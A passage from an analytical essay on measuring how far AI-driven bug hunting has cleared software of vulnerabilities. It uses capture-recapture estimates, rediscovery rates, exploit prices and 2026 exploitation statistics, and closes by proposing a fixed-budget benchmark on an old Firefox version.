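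A falling price therefore doesn't prove that the program is still full of bugs. We should compare the number of bugs each new model finds in its first scan, which here fell from 30 to 3.5. If the program had 50 hard vulnerabilities instead of five, the new model's first scan would find about 22, and the developers would know that they still had many left to find.

This measure works on a real program only if the code, budget and instructions stay the same. The published costs of finding bugs in DARPA's contest and with Mythos can't be compared this way, because the programs, models and standards for counting a bug all differed.

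### When two searchers find the same bug

How many bugs two separate searches have in common indicates what share of all the bugs each has found. If attackers hold 100 vulnerabilities and defenders have found six of them in their own search, the defenders have probably found about 6 percent of all vulnerabilities of that kind.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that within a year, outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a private collection. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL and estimated that somebody rediscovers 15 to 20 percent within a year. The figures measure different things, because Ablon and Bogart compared secret exploits with public disclosures, while Herr and colleagues relied mostly on duplicate reports to software makers, which often come from people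 who search popular products with similar tools. By either estimate, before today's AI, most of the bugs an attacker found stayed unknown to defenders for at least a year.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. They mark the fish in the first catch, put them back and count how many turn up in the second. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for software bugs.

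Suppose searcher A finds 60 bugs in a program and searcher B finds 50, of which 30 are on both lists. B found half of A's bugs. If B's search was independent of A's, B probably found about half of all the bugs, so the total N satisfies

30 / 60 = 50 / N, which gives N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different bugs, so about 20 are still in the program. That estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. The usual formula for the error gives a total between about 84 and 115, which would leave between about 4 and 35 bugs.

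A bigger danger is that both searchers tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose the program has 50 easy bugs, which each searcher finds with probability 0.9, and 50 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. Each searcher finds 45 + 5 = 50. They have about 50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01 = 41 of these in common. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 bugs. They have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that two are left, when 41 actually remain.

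AI searchers are likely to have this problem, especially if they use the same model. In the smart contract test, eight agents all missed the same four flaws, so no calculation based on the overlap in their findings could have revealed those flaws.

The estimate can also be too high. If A searches mostly the front half of a program and B mostly the back half, their lists hardly overlap and the formula gives a very high number of bugs. Something similar may be happening with Firefox, where OpenAI and Mozilla's staff seem to be finding different kinds of bug. According to Tamindir, none of the 41 flaws that OpenAI reported in Firefox 159 allowed an escape from the sandbox, while Mozilla's staff reported 12 of the 13 that did. Outsiders can't work out the overlap, because the advisory credits each flaw to only one reporter.

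A third searcher can test the estimate. If 80 of an estimated 100 bugs are known, about 80 percent of the bugs an independent searcher finds should already be on the list. If only half are, the total is closer to 80 / 0.5 = 160. The third searcher should be as different as possible from the others, for example a fuzzer or a person if the first two were language models.

### How 2026 compares

No single one of these measures can settle the dispute, but together they can point in one direction or the other:

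| Measure | Supports the d/acc claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in an unchanged version | Each new model's first scan finds fewer | Each new model finds as many as the one before |
| Age of newly found bugs | Falls from years to months | Stays at several years |
| Price of an exploit per month of use | Rises | Falls |
| Overlap between different kinds of searcher | Rises toward 100% | Stays low |
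| Attacks through software flaws | Fall for several years while detection stays as good | Keep rising, even against well-maintained products |

The attack data for 2026 so far looks bad for defenders. VulnCheck's and Google's lists of exploited vulnerabilities both grew, although by very different amounts. The growth varied by type of software. Zero Day Clock counts 674 vulnerabilities that first appeared on lists of exploited flaws between January and August. Of these, 206 were in web publishing tools and their plugins, 114 in network equipment and only 12 in browsers. Since 2021, the monthly number has risen from 6.1 to 25.8 for web publishing, but only from 6.9 to 7.3 for operating systems.

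This fits Schneier and Raghavan's expectation that phones and browsers would hold up while systems that nobody patches would get worse. Hidden attacks could explain part of the pattern, though. The decoy servers that record much of this activity have detected attempts on 45 percent of the exploited flaws in network devices, but only 2 percent of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple's products.

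Attackers don't seem to favor bugs that AI has found. Garrity confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. He concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest" and that wider access to strong models probably helps defenders more. His data end in June, and attacks often come months after publication. Google's figures through August, which include the jump in zero-days, are less reassuring. Google also found that half of the flaws AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of others, though mainly because researchers point AI at critical systems.

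The evidence from bug searches is more limited. New models were still finding dozens of old bugs in Firefox in the autumn, so these searches don't yet support Buterin's view, though rising exploit prices did up to 2024. For almost every important program, we also don't know how much the bugs found by different searchers overlap.

All of this fits both the rough transition that Buterin and Schneier predicted and the view that AI will favor attackers permanently. To tell the two views apart, a software maker could choose an old version of a program, give every new model the same budget to search it, and publish how many bugs each model finds and how many of those bugs others had already found. Firefox ESR 115 would suit this test even after its support ends, provided that Mozilla keeps the details of the bugs private while people still use that version.
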